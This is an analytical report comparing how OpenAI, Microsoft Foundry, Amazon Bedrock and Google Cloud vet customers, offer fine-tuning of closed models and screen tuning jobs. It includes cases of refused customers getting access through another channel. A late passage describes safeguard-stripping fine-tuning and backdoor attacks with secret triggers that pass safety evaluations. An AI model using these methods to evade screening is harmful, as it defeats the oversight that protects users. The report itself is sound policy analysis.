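# Inconsistent customer vetting across AI developers and cloud resellers

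## How one model reaches customers through several channels, and where it can be fine-tuned

Customer vetting means the checks a seller makes before giving a customer access to a model: who the customer is, who owns it, and what it wants the model for. The model's developer, the company that trained it, makes some of these checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known developers. But most leading models are also sold by resellers, which are cloud companies that sell access to models other companies trained. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do this. Each route by which a customer can get a given model is called a channel. The seller in each channel may decide for itself whom to admit, so a customer rejected in one channel can apply for the same model through another and may get in.

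How much that matters depends on how separate the channels are and what customers can do once they have access. Most customers only send a model requests and read its answers. Some want to fine-tune the model by training it further on their own material, which changes how it behaves. Far fewer channels allow fine-tuning, and the options narrowed during 2026.

### The routes to a model

The most direct way to get access to a model is through its developer. A customer opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, accepts the company's terms, and sends requests to its API (the interface through which the customer's software calls the model). The developer runs the service, often on rented hardware, and can see the requests and the answers. If it suspects misuse, it has both the usage records and the customer's account information, and it can close the account.

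On Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and runs the servers on which it answers customers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* names AWS as the data processor for this traffic, meaning the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. AWS promises customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic or any third party. On these terms, Anthropic does not see what Bedrock customers ask its model. Someone Anthropic had banned for misuse would look like any other customer in Bedrock's traffic, unless the two companies shared information some other way.

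Customers can get OpenAI's models through at least three channels: OpenAI itself, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. Foundry, Microsoft's model service, includes the older Azure OpenAI, and began selling GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Bedrock, the newest of the three, opened GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to production use on 1 June. According to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), the price matches OpenAI's own, and the spending counts towards commitments a customer has already made to AWS. With prices equal, a customer chooses a channel for convenience, because its finance department already deals with Amazon, or because that channel will accept it as a customer.

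Google both develops AI models and resells other companies' models. It sells both through its cloud service, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Google Cloud Agent Platform for short, and Vertex AI until 2026). Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that the platform added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day before Gemini 4 Carbon became generally available there.

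A customer may use a model on one company's servers under a contract with another. Microsoft sells some of the models in its Foundry catalogue itself, through its cloud, Azure. These include models from OpenAI, xAI and several others. Anthropic sells Claude through Azure Marketplace, an online shop where outside companies sell to Azure's customers. AWS has a similar shop. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the documentation for an older and smaller Anthropic model, describes the model as a third-party product whose charges appear on the AWS bill under the model provider's name, and links to a separate end-user licence agreement. AWS ran the servers, and customers who used the model through Bedrock had a cloud agreement with AWS as well as the model licence.

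On 11 May 2026, AWS announced Claude Platform on AWS and said that no other cloud provider had yet offered Anthropic's native platform (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in with AWS credentials and pay through AWS, as they do with Bedrock, but the service is otherwise nearly the same as Anthropic's own. According to AWS's technical documentation, Amazon handles log-in, access controls and billing, while the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. The data leaves AWS's security boundary, and the two companies act as independent data processors. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the customer ticks one box at sign-up to accept both Anthropic's End User License Agreement and the AWS Customer Agreement, and then sets up an organisation with Anthropic.

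A company with one AWS account can therefore buy Claude in two ways, both charged to the same bill. With Bedrock, AWS handles the traffic and Anthropic does not see it. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the traffic and can look into the customer's organisation in its own system. The model can be the same in both cases, but the choice of product largely determines which company could have noticed a bad customer.

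Other companies also build products on top of any of these services. OpenRouter, for example, gives its users a single connection to many developers' models. Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* includes OpenRouter's endorsement of Claude Platform on AWS, which OpenRouter uses to supply Claude to its users. The user deals with OpenRouter, OpenRouter deals with AWS and Anthropic, and Anthropic runs the model. A request goes to OpenRouter first, then reaches Anthropic from OpenRouter's account. Whether Anthropic can tell one user from another depends on what OpenRouter passes along.

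Google faces the same difficulty with companies that resell Gemini, and has partly addressed it. Since 11 November 2026, Google Cloud has let API resellers, and apps with many users, attach an anonymised label for each user to the requests they send. Google can then trace a breach of its rules to one user instead of acting against the reseller's whole project. The label is optional, and it doesn't tell Google who the user is. If the reseller drops that user, the provider of the next product they use can't recognise them from Google's label.

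Customers can also now set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to run on an OpenAI model through Amazon's Bedrock service. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, an October 2026 guide for developers, notes in passing that users can't tell from an API who trained the model behind it or who operates it.

### What fine-tuning is

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and using the trained model on new input, called inference, does not change them. Fine-tuning, which Microsoft defines as training an existing model further on data for a particular task, does change them. Putting longer instructions into each request is not fine-tuning, because it does not change the weights.

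For closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, the customer has to hire the process from someone who holds them. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives a fair picture of how it goes:

1. The customer prepares a file of sample conversations, each with a request and the answer the model ought to give. The service wants at least ten. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones and considers hundreds or thousands the better practice.
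2. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and submits the job, which takes minutes or hours.
3. The service runs through the examples one or more times, shifting the parameters towards the sample answers, and saves a working copy of the model, a checkpoint, after each pass.
4. The customer deploys the copy it prefers and from then on calls it like any other model.

Microsoft fine-tunes models with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so the tuned model computes with W + BA. Training B and A is quick and cheap because they hold far fewer numbers than W.

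Learning from sample answers in this way is supervised fine-tuning. Foundry also offers direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the responses people prefer, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies problems and a grader. The grader, which can be a text match, another model or a short program, scores the model's attempt at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a puzzle in which the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more than the other methods, and Microsoft automatically pauses a job when the bill reaches $5,000 so that the customer can decide whether to continue.

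Fine-tuning does not change the model that other customers use. When Bedrock offered fine-tuning for Claude, for instance, it trained a separate copy that only the customer who requested it could access, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

Fine-tuning calls for more caution than ordinary use because further training can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. A channel can respond by vetting the customer or by screening the job, which means checking the training data beforehand or testing the resulting model. Microsoft does some of this screening. For example, when a customer pauses the training of an OpenAI model on Foundry, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it makes the checkpoint available to deploy.

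### Which closed models customers can tune, and where

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and fine-tune it without a seller's approval, so vetting can only restrict the fine-tuning of closed models. This section describes where the three big developers' closed models can be fine-tuned as of 5 December 2026. It relies mostly on what the sellers publish about launches and retirements: OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns, Microsoft's schedule of June 2026, Google Cloud's release notes up to 23 November, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

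| Closed model | Channel offering tuning | Who can start a new job | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Organisations that have tuned before and still use a tuned model | 6 January 2027 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Microsoft Foundry | Existing customers (newcomers until 14 October 2026) | 14 April 2027 or later | Microsoft, June 2026 |
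| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Foundry | Existing customers (newcomers until 1 October 2026) | 1 April 2027 or later | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| o4-mini | Microsoft Foundry | Existing customers (newcomers until 16 October 2026) | 16 April 2027 or later | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| GPT-5 (reinforcement fine-tuning) | Microsoft Foundry | Customers with an invitation | 6 February 2027 or later | Microsoft, June 2026 |
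| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and later | None on Microsoft's list or in AWS's launch notice | – | – | Microsoft, May 2026; AWS, June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud Agent Platform | Customers generally, since 20 November 2026 | No end date | Google Cloud, November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | None in the launch notices | – | – | Google Cloud, November 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None now; formerly Bedrock | – | Ended 10 March 2026 | AWS, late 2026 |

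OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting them from everyone on 6 January 2027. A customer quoted OpenAI's email about winding down the fine-tuning API and platform in a thread on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. According to the software company Tessl's blog, OpenAI told developers it was doing this because newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

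OpenAI already offered few models for fine-tuning. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer counted only the GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI had set shutdown dates in 2026 for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and neither is still on its list of coming shutdowns, so both have probably been shut down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every version customers have tuned from them. A customer who starts a fine-tuning job on the last permitted day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

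This was a product decision. OpenAI's cut-offs in May and July depended only on an account's history of use. A hospital that had never tuned a model could no longer start on 7 May, while a customer with bad intentions who had run a tuning job in April would have kept access. The notice covers only self-serve tuning, so it does not rule out tuning that OpenAI arranges privately with particular customers.

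The hospital could have gone to Microsoft, which in May 2026 listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, all three sizes of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as generally available for fine-tuning in Foundry. According to Microsoft's documentation, a customer needed an Azure subscription (free to create), a Foundry project, and the right role within that project, which the customer's own administrator can assign. These requirements were in addition to any identity checks on new subscribers.

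Microsoft had been courting such customers for months. In February, an employee posting as davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Foundry would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those two models from April, and invited new customers to bring their training data and reuse their OpenAI code. Moving a fine-tuning project from the developer to the reseller therefore required a new contract but little engineering. The customers who moved in May 2026 had not failed any check. But an applicant that OpenAI had rejected on its merits could have taken the same training file and code to Microsoft. Unless OpenAI had told Microsoft about the refusal, the applicant's access would have depended on Microsoft's checks alone.

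Microsoft has also been restricting fine-tuning on Foundry, though the dates keep changing. Its February post gave new customers until 31 March to become tuning customers for GPT-4o, and promised existing customers training until at least the end of September (the post mistakenly says 31 September). By June, Microsoft had extended training for existing customers by six months and was accepting new ones until the base models retired in October. If it kept to the June schedule, Foundry stopped taking new tuning customers for these models between 1 and 16 October 2026, but Microsoft may well have extended the deadline again.

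"Existing customer" can also refer to a single Azure subscription rather than a whole organisation. For ordinary deployments of a model it is phasing out, Microsoft checks whether the subscription has ever deployed that version, and a new subscription from the same organisation does not inherit access. If Microsoft applies the same test to fine-tuning, a company could be an existing customer through one subscription but not another. Like OpenAI's cut-offs, the test is based on an account's history and does not show whether anyone has looked into the company behind it.

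GPT-5 is the exception in the table because staff at the channel choose which customers can fine-tune it. Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to what it calls gated general availability in May 2026, and customers who want it must ask their Microsoft account team. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026, while Microsoft, according to its June schedule, will keep it running until February.

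Amazon Bedrock has a fine-tuning service with "OpenAI-compatible" APIs, a term that describes the format of the calls. The May 2026 version of AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* lists only two models for the service: gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released with open weights, and Qwen3 32B, an open-weight Chinese model. When GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 arrived on Bedrock in June, AWS's announcement did not mention tuning. On this evidence, a customer who lost access at OpenAI in May could not have tuned a closed OpenAI model through Amazon instead.

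Claude's fine-tuning history is even shorter. In November 2024 AWS made fine-tuning generally available for Claude 3 Haiku, only in its Oregon region, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning any Claude model. So customers never had a second channel for fine-tuning Claude, and Anthropic's own service did not offer it. On 10 March 2026 AWS moved the model in Oregon to Legacy status, which bars new tuning jobs. Customers could keep using versions they had already tuned until 10 September, when AWS withdrew the model there. No later Claude model seems to have replaced it as an option for fine-tuning.

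Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on the Google Cloud Agent Platform on 20 November 2026, in the United States and the European Union. Customers can also further tune a model that has already been tuned. Google's notices for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, all from the same month, describe features and prices in detail but don't mention tuning. Microsoft now also lets customers adapt its own MAI models, for which it is both the developer and the channel. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* describes the private service it offers for this, Frontier Tuning.

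GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are the only models in the table that can be fine-tuned through two channels. Each channel offers this only to its existing customers, and the overlap ends on 6 January 2027. Most of the newest models have no self-serve fine-tuning on any channel. An applicant refused fine-tuning of a closed model will therefore seldom find another seller that offers it for the same model, though a different model may meet the applicant's needs. Gemini 3.8 Flash might work as well as GPT-4.1, and an open-weight model can be fine-tuned without a seller's approval.

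The number of channels for ordinary use grew over the same months. Claude Platform on AWS opened four days after OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations, and GPT-5.5 became available on Bedrock three weeks later. In November, Google began selling Claude Fable 5.2 and Microsoft began selling GPT-6.2.

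## What each channel checks before it admits a customer

A hypothetical software company in Ghent, Belgium, has twenty employees and sorts accident claims for insurers by type and urgency. It has a registered name, a website and a company credit card. It wants a model to read the claims, and later to fine-tune one on claims its staff have already sorted. No seller has an obvious reason to turn this company away, so its path through each channel shows what an ordinary applicant has to do.

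AI developers and cloud resellers probably all do more vetting than they publish. Large cloud companies probably run fraud and sanctions checks that they don't describe, and the special programmes for cybersecurity work have their own, stricter rules.

### OpenAI

The company can open an account without proving who it is, because OpenAI asks for proof only before giving access to certain models, features and programmes. Its location matters from the start, since OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses its API, or offers access to it, from outside its list of supported countries, which includes Belgium.

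OpenAI's organisation verification, introduced in April 2025, added proof of identity, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Someone at the organisation had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, so despite its name, the check mostly established the identity of one person. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations were not eligible.

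By October 2026 OpenAI also had a check on the business. Its *API Organization Verification* describes a business part and an identity part, and an applicant may need either or both. For the business part, the Ghent company gives its legal name, its address, and its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence of the applicant's authority to apply. It may compare all this with business registers or tax records and run "compliance or risk screening", which it doesn't explain. For the identity part, an employee photographs an original ID and may have to take a selfie. One person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if they try more than once.

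A refused applicant keeps whatever access it already had. OpenAI lists common causes of refusal, such as a blurred document, a name that doesn't match, or an organisation that fails its eligibility requirements, but it won't give details of a particular decision. Staff can't override the result. The applicant can retry or appeal only if the refusal notice says so.

This process turns away some people who have done nothing wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant blamed a failed verification on software that had misread the language of the documents. The reply was that OpenAI didn't support retries and that support staff couldn't reset the process. If another seller heard only that OpenAI had failed to verify this applicant, it couldn't tell whether the cause was a scanning error or a forged passport.

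OpenAI did require organisations to be verified when it opened reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini in 2025, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a first-hand report on the Alignment Forum, says that someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, and that OpenAI accepted the author's immediately. The author thought an account might also need a certain usage tier, but noted that spending $1,000 on the API was enough to reach tier 5. The Ghent company could have passed these checks in an afternoon with one employee's passport and at most $1,000 of API usage.

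OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new organisations. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model the company offered for reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft would probably not have admitted the Ghent company to Azure OpenAI in 2024. The July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* restricted the service to approved enterprise customers and partners. Applicants had to fill in a registration form and attest to each use they planned. They could then use the service only for those purposes, and had to submit another form to add one. Microsoft decided whom to approve at its own discretion, after what it called a vetting process.

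According to an FAQ that Microsoft still had online in 2025, the company replied to applications within 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer, and denied any that came from a personal email address. Only "managed" customers were eligible, meaning those who worked directly with a Microsoft account team, which a firm of twenty people may well not have. Microsoft was not taking requests to become a managed customer, but it invited others to submit the form in case it could offer them a place in an eligibility programme.

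By June 2026 Microsoft had reversed the rule, and it now treats all Azure customers as eligible for the models it sells itself, unless the service indicates otherwise. Customers have to register only to use a model marked Limited Access or to get approval to change certain safeguards. In all other cases, the Ghent company can create an Azure subscription and deploy a model without describing its business or purpose.

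Microsoft tends to require the form again for the strongest models. In September 2025, it required registration for GPT-5 but not for the mini, nano and chat versions, and waived it for customers who already had access to o3, an earlier reasoning model (Microsoft, 2025). About a year later, GPT-6 Astra also began its rollout through the Limited Access Program, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra*. Microsoft sets the eligibility criteria for such models but doesn't list those criteria on its page about the rule.

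Microsoft is stricter with customers who want less supervision. Any customer can adjust how severe a request or answer must be before the content filters, now called guardrails, act on it. Turning the filters partly or fully off requires approval, as does any change to abuse monitoring, the system that looks for misuse in customers' traffic. Microsoft considers these requests only from customers with an account team or in an eligible programme, so the Ghent company would probably have to leave both on. Focusing on monitoring is sensible if it works, because Microsoft can then catch misuse whatever the customer might have written on a form. However, Microsoft does not examine an ordinary customer's purpose until something in the traffic looks wrong.

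Access to Claude on Foundry depends on the type of subscription, its billing status, its region and the regions Anthropic supports, according to Microsoft's deployment guide. Another Microsoft guide rules out free trials, student accounts, accounts that run on credits, enterprise accounts in South Korea, and Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which customers buy through a Microsoft partner. The Ghent company should therefore qualify if it pays Microsoft directly, but may not if it buys Azure through a local IT supplier, even though its business and plans are the same.

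In spring 2026, Microsoft let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 with no more vetting than they needed to use the model. Only GPT-5 required an invitation to fine-tune.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon dropped most of its admission steps in October 2025. Before then, customers had to switch on each model by hand. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that users in all commercial regions would have immediate access by default. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* notes that the change retired the page where customers requested models, and points administrators to AWS's ordinary access controls. Those controls let a company limit what its own staff can use, but they don't help AWS decide which companies to admit.

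Anthropic's models are the exception, because they still require a form the first time a customer uses one. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the form has fields for:

- the company's name and website;
- its industry;
- whether the users will be inside the company, outside it or both;
- the intended use, in up to 8,192 characters.

An individual without a company website can give a portfolio or GitHub profile instead. The form has no field for the company's owners or country, and AWS doesn't ask for documents to support the answers.

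AWS attributes the requirement to Anthropic but doesn't say who, if anyone, reads the form. In the commercial regions, AWS grants access immediately after a successful submission, so nobody can weigh the answers first. An investigator could still use them later, for example if a customer said it was building an insurance tool but its traffic showed it probing other companies' networks. Anthropic doesn't see Bedrock customers' traffic, so AWS would have to make that comparison or help with it, and AWS doesn't describe doing either.

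Some customers also don't have to fill in the form themselves. A company can submit it once from its main account, and the result then applies to the other accounts in its AWS organisation, even if a subsidiary has quite different plans. AWS also waives the form for customers who reach Anthropic's models through `bedrock-mantle`, one of the web addresses that customers' software can send requests to. AWS doesn't explain this exemption in its documentation.

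The form can lead to refusal in GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for US government work. According to the documentation there, AWS will notify customers whether access "is granted or denied based on your answers". The evidence is thinner for the commercial regions. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a question on AWS's forum, a customer reported that the system had rejected the form with a message that the account was not authorised and a suggestion to open a support case with details of the intended use. The customer had already checked permissions, payment and billing. The message is consistent with either AWS having doubts about this customer or a technical hold on the account.

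The Ghent company would fill in the form in a few minutes and start using Claude. It wouldn't need the form to use OpenAI's models on Bedrock, because the requirement covers only Anthropic's models. Bedrock does not appear to offer new fine-tuning jobs on either developer's closed models.

### Google Cloud

Google Cloud enables Claude for a project, a container that holds a customer's services and billing. Following the steps in Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, the Ghent company creates an account and a project, turns on billing, enables the platform's API, opens the page for the Claude model it wants and clicks Enable. Anthropic adds one condition, which is that customers can't accept the terms or enable Claude if their billing account belongs to a reseller that Anthropic has prohibited from selling its products. Google tells such customers to contact the reseller.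 Anthropic also recommends, but doesn't require, that customers log their requests and answers for 30 days to record any misuse.

Posts on Google's developer forums suggest that getting access can involve more than those steps. In *Claude Sonnet 4.6 access request ends with "Service unavailable"*, a user in Nicaragua with a personal account described getting an error message after completing an Anthropic access form. The user couldn't tell whether the request had gone through, was waiting for review or had been refused. In *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a customer found that Google had set its quota, the amount of use it allows, to zero. The system's stated reason was a lack of usage history. A quota of zero is in practice a refusal, and a new company can hardly avoid it because it has no usage history.

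Approval can also differ between models and between projects. In *Request allowlist access for claude-opus-5 (Vertex AI)*, Carlos_Rossi_Souto's project could use Claude Sonnet 5 but not Claude Opus 5, and a reply referred him to a sales representative. Only customers, or in this case projects, on an allowlist can use a restricted model or feature. Google's own models can have allowlists too. In *Request: Allowlist access for Gemini 3.5 Computer Use*, a customer paid for two projects with the same card, but only one project could use a tool that lets Gemini operate a computer. Another user advised opening a case with Google Cloud support.

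These four forum threads show that an applicant can fail to get access without learning whether anyone made a decision. They can't show how often this happens, because people post on these forums when something has gone wrong. Some of these customers may also have run into a bug.

Google, like Microsoft, has had a separate procedure for removing safety filters. Its 2024 *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form* covered filters in Google's products for building agents. An authorised representative gave the organisation's name, website and use cases, and Google typically put approved customers on the allowlist within 3 to 5 business days. Microsoft's rule that applicants need an account team or a place in an eligible programme is harder for a small company to meet than Google's requirements.

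### How the checks compare

The table covers ordinary access in late 2026. "Not published" means the seller's admission pages described above don't cover the point. A seller's terms may still forbid some customers that these steps wouldn't catch.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry (models Microsoft sells) | Amazon Bedrock (Claude) | Google Cloud Agent Platform (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID, business records or both, for some models and features | Not published, beyond an Azure account | Company name and website, without documents | Not published, beyond an account with billing |
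| Ownership | Not published | Not published | No question on the form | Not published |
| Country | Supported countries only | Not published | No question on the form | Not published |
| Intended use | May ask during business verification | No question for ordinary models | Written description | Not published; a user reports an Anthropic form |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Microsoft, for Limited Access models; otherwise access is open | No reader named; access is immediate | Not published |
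| Reasons given | General list of causes, no details of the decision | Not published | Not published | Not published; users report error codes |
| Appeal | Only if the notice offers one | Not published | Support case, according to one user's error message | Not published; forum replies point to sales or support |
| Source | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |

Sellers' standards differ partly in strictness. Several have asked what a customer wants the model for, but they have used the answers differently. In 2024, Microsoft could reject an applicant based on the answer, and it held approved customers to the uses they had declared. OpenAI can now decline a business after asking. AWS asks but grants access immediately.

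Mostly, though, the sellers differ in what they check. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity. Amazon asks Bedrock customers to describe their project. For Claude, Microsoft checks how the customer pays for Azure, and Google checks which reseller handles the bill. These checks are hard to rank by strictness because each one stops different people. An employee with a damaged passport could fail at OpenAI and have no trouble on Bedrock. A student with free Azure credits can't use Claude on Foundry but could describe a class project on Amazon's form and start at once. A fraudster with a real passport and a paid-up account might pass all four checks.

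Claude is the clearest example because the developer is the same in three of these channels. Amazon's cloud applies Anthropic's requirements through a questionnaire, Google's through a ban on certain resellers, and Microsoft's through a list of supported regions and restrictions on subscription types. Anthropic may have good reasons for the variation, such as differences in what each cloud already knows about its customers, but applicants for the same model face three different tests.

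None of the four channels publicly describes a check on who owns the customer, though OpenAI's risk screening might include one. Without such a check, a front company with a decent website would look much like the company in Ghent.

### Job screening

If a customer wants to fine-tune a model, the seller can also screen the fine-tuning job, no matter how little it knows about the customer.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a 2025 version that covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes both checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The job fails if the scan finds material above a set severity level. If the data pass, Microsoft trains the model and then tests it in simulated conversations for harmful answers in the same four categories. A model that gives too many can't be deployed. After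 either kind of failure, Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused it and doesn't charge for the job.

These thresholds are the same for everyone. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a training job that failed because the check flagged 70 items in the data as violent. Microsoft had vetted Ayala's organisation and approved it to modify content filters, but the check took no account of that approval. Ayala explained that the organisation needed the flagged examples to build a classifier. The Ghent company could easily have the same trouble, since accident claims often describe injuries.

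Microsoft saves only the final result of the evaluation, deployable or not deployable, and doesn't store training data as part of the process. The customer's uploaded file can stay in its workspace until the customer deletes it, so that evidence may survive for a while. But an investigator couldn't learn from the saved result what the customer had tried to teach the model, and another seller would learn even less.

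OpenAI's process is similar, with a longer list of test categories. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, automated screening of the training file begins when the customer starts a job. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company checks all fine-tuned models.

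OpenAI lists thirteen categories and Microsoft four, partly because OpenAI divides some more finely. It counts hate and threatening hate separately and splits self-harm in two. But it also has categories for illicit advice and sensitive data, which have no equivalent on Microsoft's published list. A model tuned to explain how to commit fraud could produce nothing in Microsoft's four categories, which are violence, sex, hate and self-harm. Neither company publishes its pass marks, so it isn't possible to say which is stricter on the categories they share.

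OpenAI's data check also seems to go beyond its public tool for flagging harmful text. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reported that the tool flagged none of their training examples, but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. The rejection message covered files with too many violating examples or files intended to produce violating outputs. A customer therefore can't be sure in advance that a file will pass.

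There is less to compare for Amazon and Google. Some of the models that Amazon Bedrock offers for tuning are open-weight, so a customer who wants to avoid screening can train them elsewhere. Google offers tuning of a closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google's admission steps for Claude don't cover tuning, so they don't show how it screens tuning jobs.

Job screening can make up for some light vetting. It catches crude attempts, such as a file full of hateful messages, whoever sends them. It also applies to every new job, so it can catch a customer whose plans changed after admission. And it deals with a problem that even perfect vetting would miss, which is that honest customers can damage a model's safeguards by accident. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes research on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. Ten training examples,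 costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise its safeguards. The research paper's title adds that this can happen "even when users do not intend to". Testing the Ghent company's tuned model might reveal that it had become more likely to write malware, but checking the company's registration or its director's passport would not.

These checks are less effective against a deliberate attacker. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes attacks in which the training data look innocuous and the finished model behaves well under evaluation. The model behaves dangerously only when the attacker supplies a secret trigger. Such a job could pass both of Microsoft's checks and both of OpenAI's. The message that tells honest customers which category failed, so they can fix their data, may also help an attacker adjust the file and try again, at no charge on Azure.

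Some training data are also harmless or dangerous depending on who has them. A security team and a criminal gang could submit the same collection of software flaws, and a seller that screens only the file has to treat them alike. To tell them apart, the seller has to know something about the customer.

Even that may not be enough if one customer trains the model and another uses it. Microsoft lets customers copy a tuned model's checkpoints from one Azure subscription to another. A seller that vetted the subscription used for training would need to check the receiving one too.

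## What happens when one channel refuses and another does not

Since 2023, several customers have reportedly obtained a model through one channel when another seller's rules would have barred them. In some cases, the two sellers had different rules. In others, they had the same rule, but one enforced it less strictly or the customer hid its identity. The cases below all concern access to models in general. In none of them did one channel refuse a customer fine-tuning and another allow it, so they apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

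### Different rules

In late June 2024, developers in China posted screenshots of an email in which OpenAI said it would soon block API traffic from outside its supported countries and territories, which didn't include mainland China or Hong Kong. The block took effect in July. Lu explains in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in either place, but developers had been able to call its API from China, on and off, for about a year. OpenAI hadn't explicitly said it would ban them until that email.

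Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models. On 25 June, the day many of these developers learned of OpenAI's decision, Microsoft's official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, published a step-by-step guide to moving a project from OpenAI to Azure OpenAI. Customers in mainland China had to apply with their company's details or a work email address, which they found fairly easy, according to Lu. Some reported using OpenAI's models to help train their own, which Microsoft said was against its terms.

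Microsoft had been offering OpenAI's models to businesses in Hong Kong since March 2023. When OpenAI curbed API access, Microsoft told reporters that nothing had changed and that eligible customers in Hong Kong would keep their access to models running in other regions. "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions," Microsoft added, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access*. OpenAI did not give its reasons for curbing access.

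OpenAI had similarly treated Microsoft's customers as Microsoft's responsibility. In spring 2024, Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens (the small units of text that sellers charge for) for Azure OpenAI through a local company. Reuters found the purchase in public tender documents and asked both companies about it. OpenAI replied that it didn't support its own services in China and that Azure OpenAI operated under Microsoft's policies, according to the Reuters report carried by Voice of America, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Microsoft didn't respond.

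Lu attributes the difference to incentives. OpenAI was a start-up without a sales quota, so it was free to leave a market over security concerns. Microsoft had five Azure regions in China and a sales team with targets, and it competed with OpenAI for customers. This is an outsider's reading, and neither company has confirmed it, but it fits well with the migration guide, since Microsoft clearly saw OpenAI's former users as potential customers.

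In October 2024 Microsoft closed Azure OpenAI to individual subscribers in mainland China. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, quotes the email to customers, which gave "local regulatory requirements" as the reason. The change brought Microsoft's restrictions closer to OpenAI's, but apparently because of Chinese regulation, since the email did not cite OpenAI's policy. Companies in mainland China could still buy access from Microsoft that OpenAI would not sell them.

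The United States military may have benefited from a similar difference. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned using its models for "military and warfare". In March 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's terms of service. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon got access.

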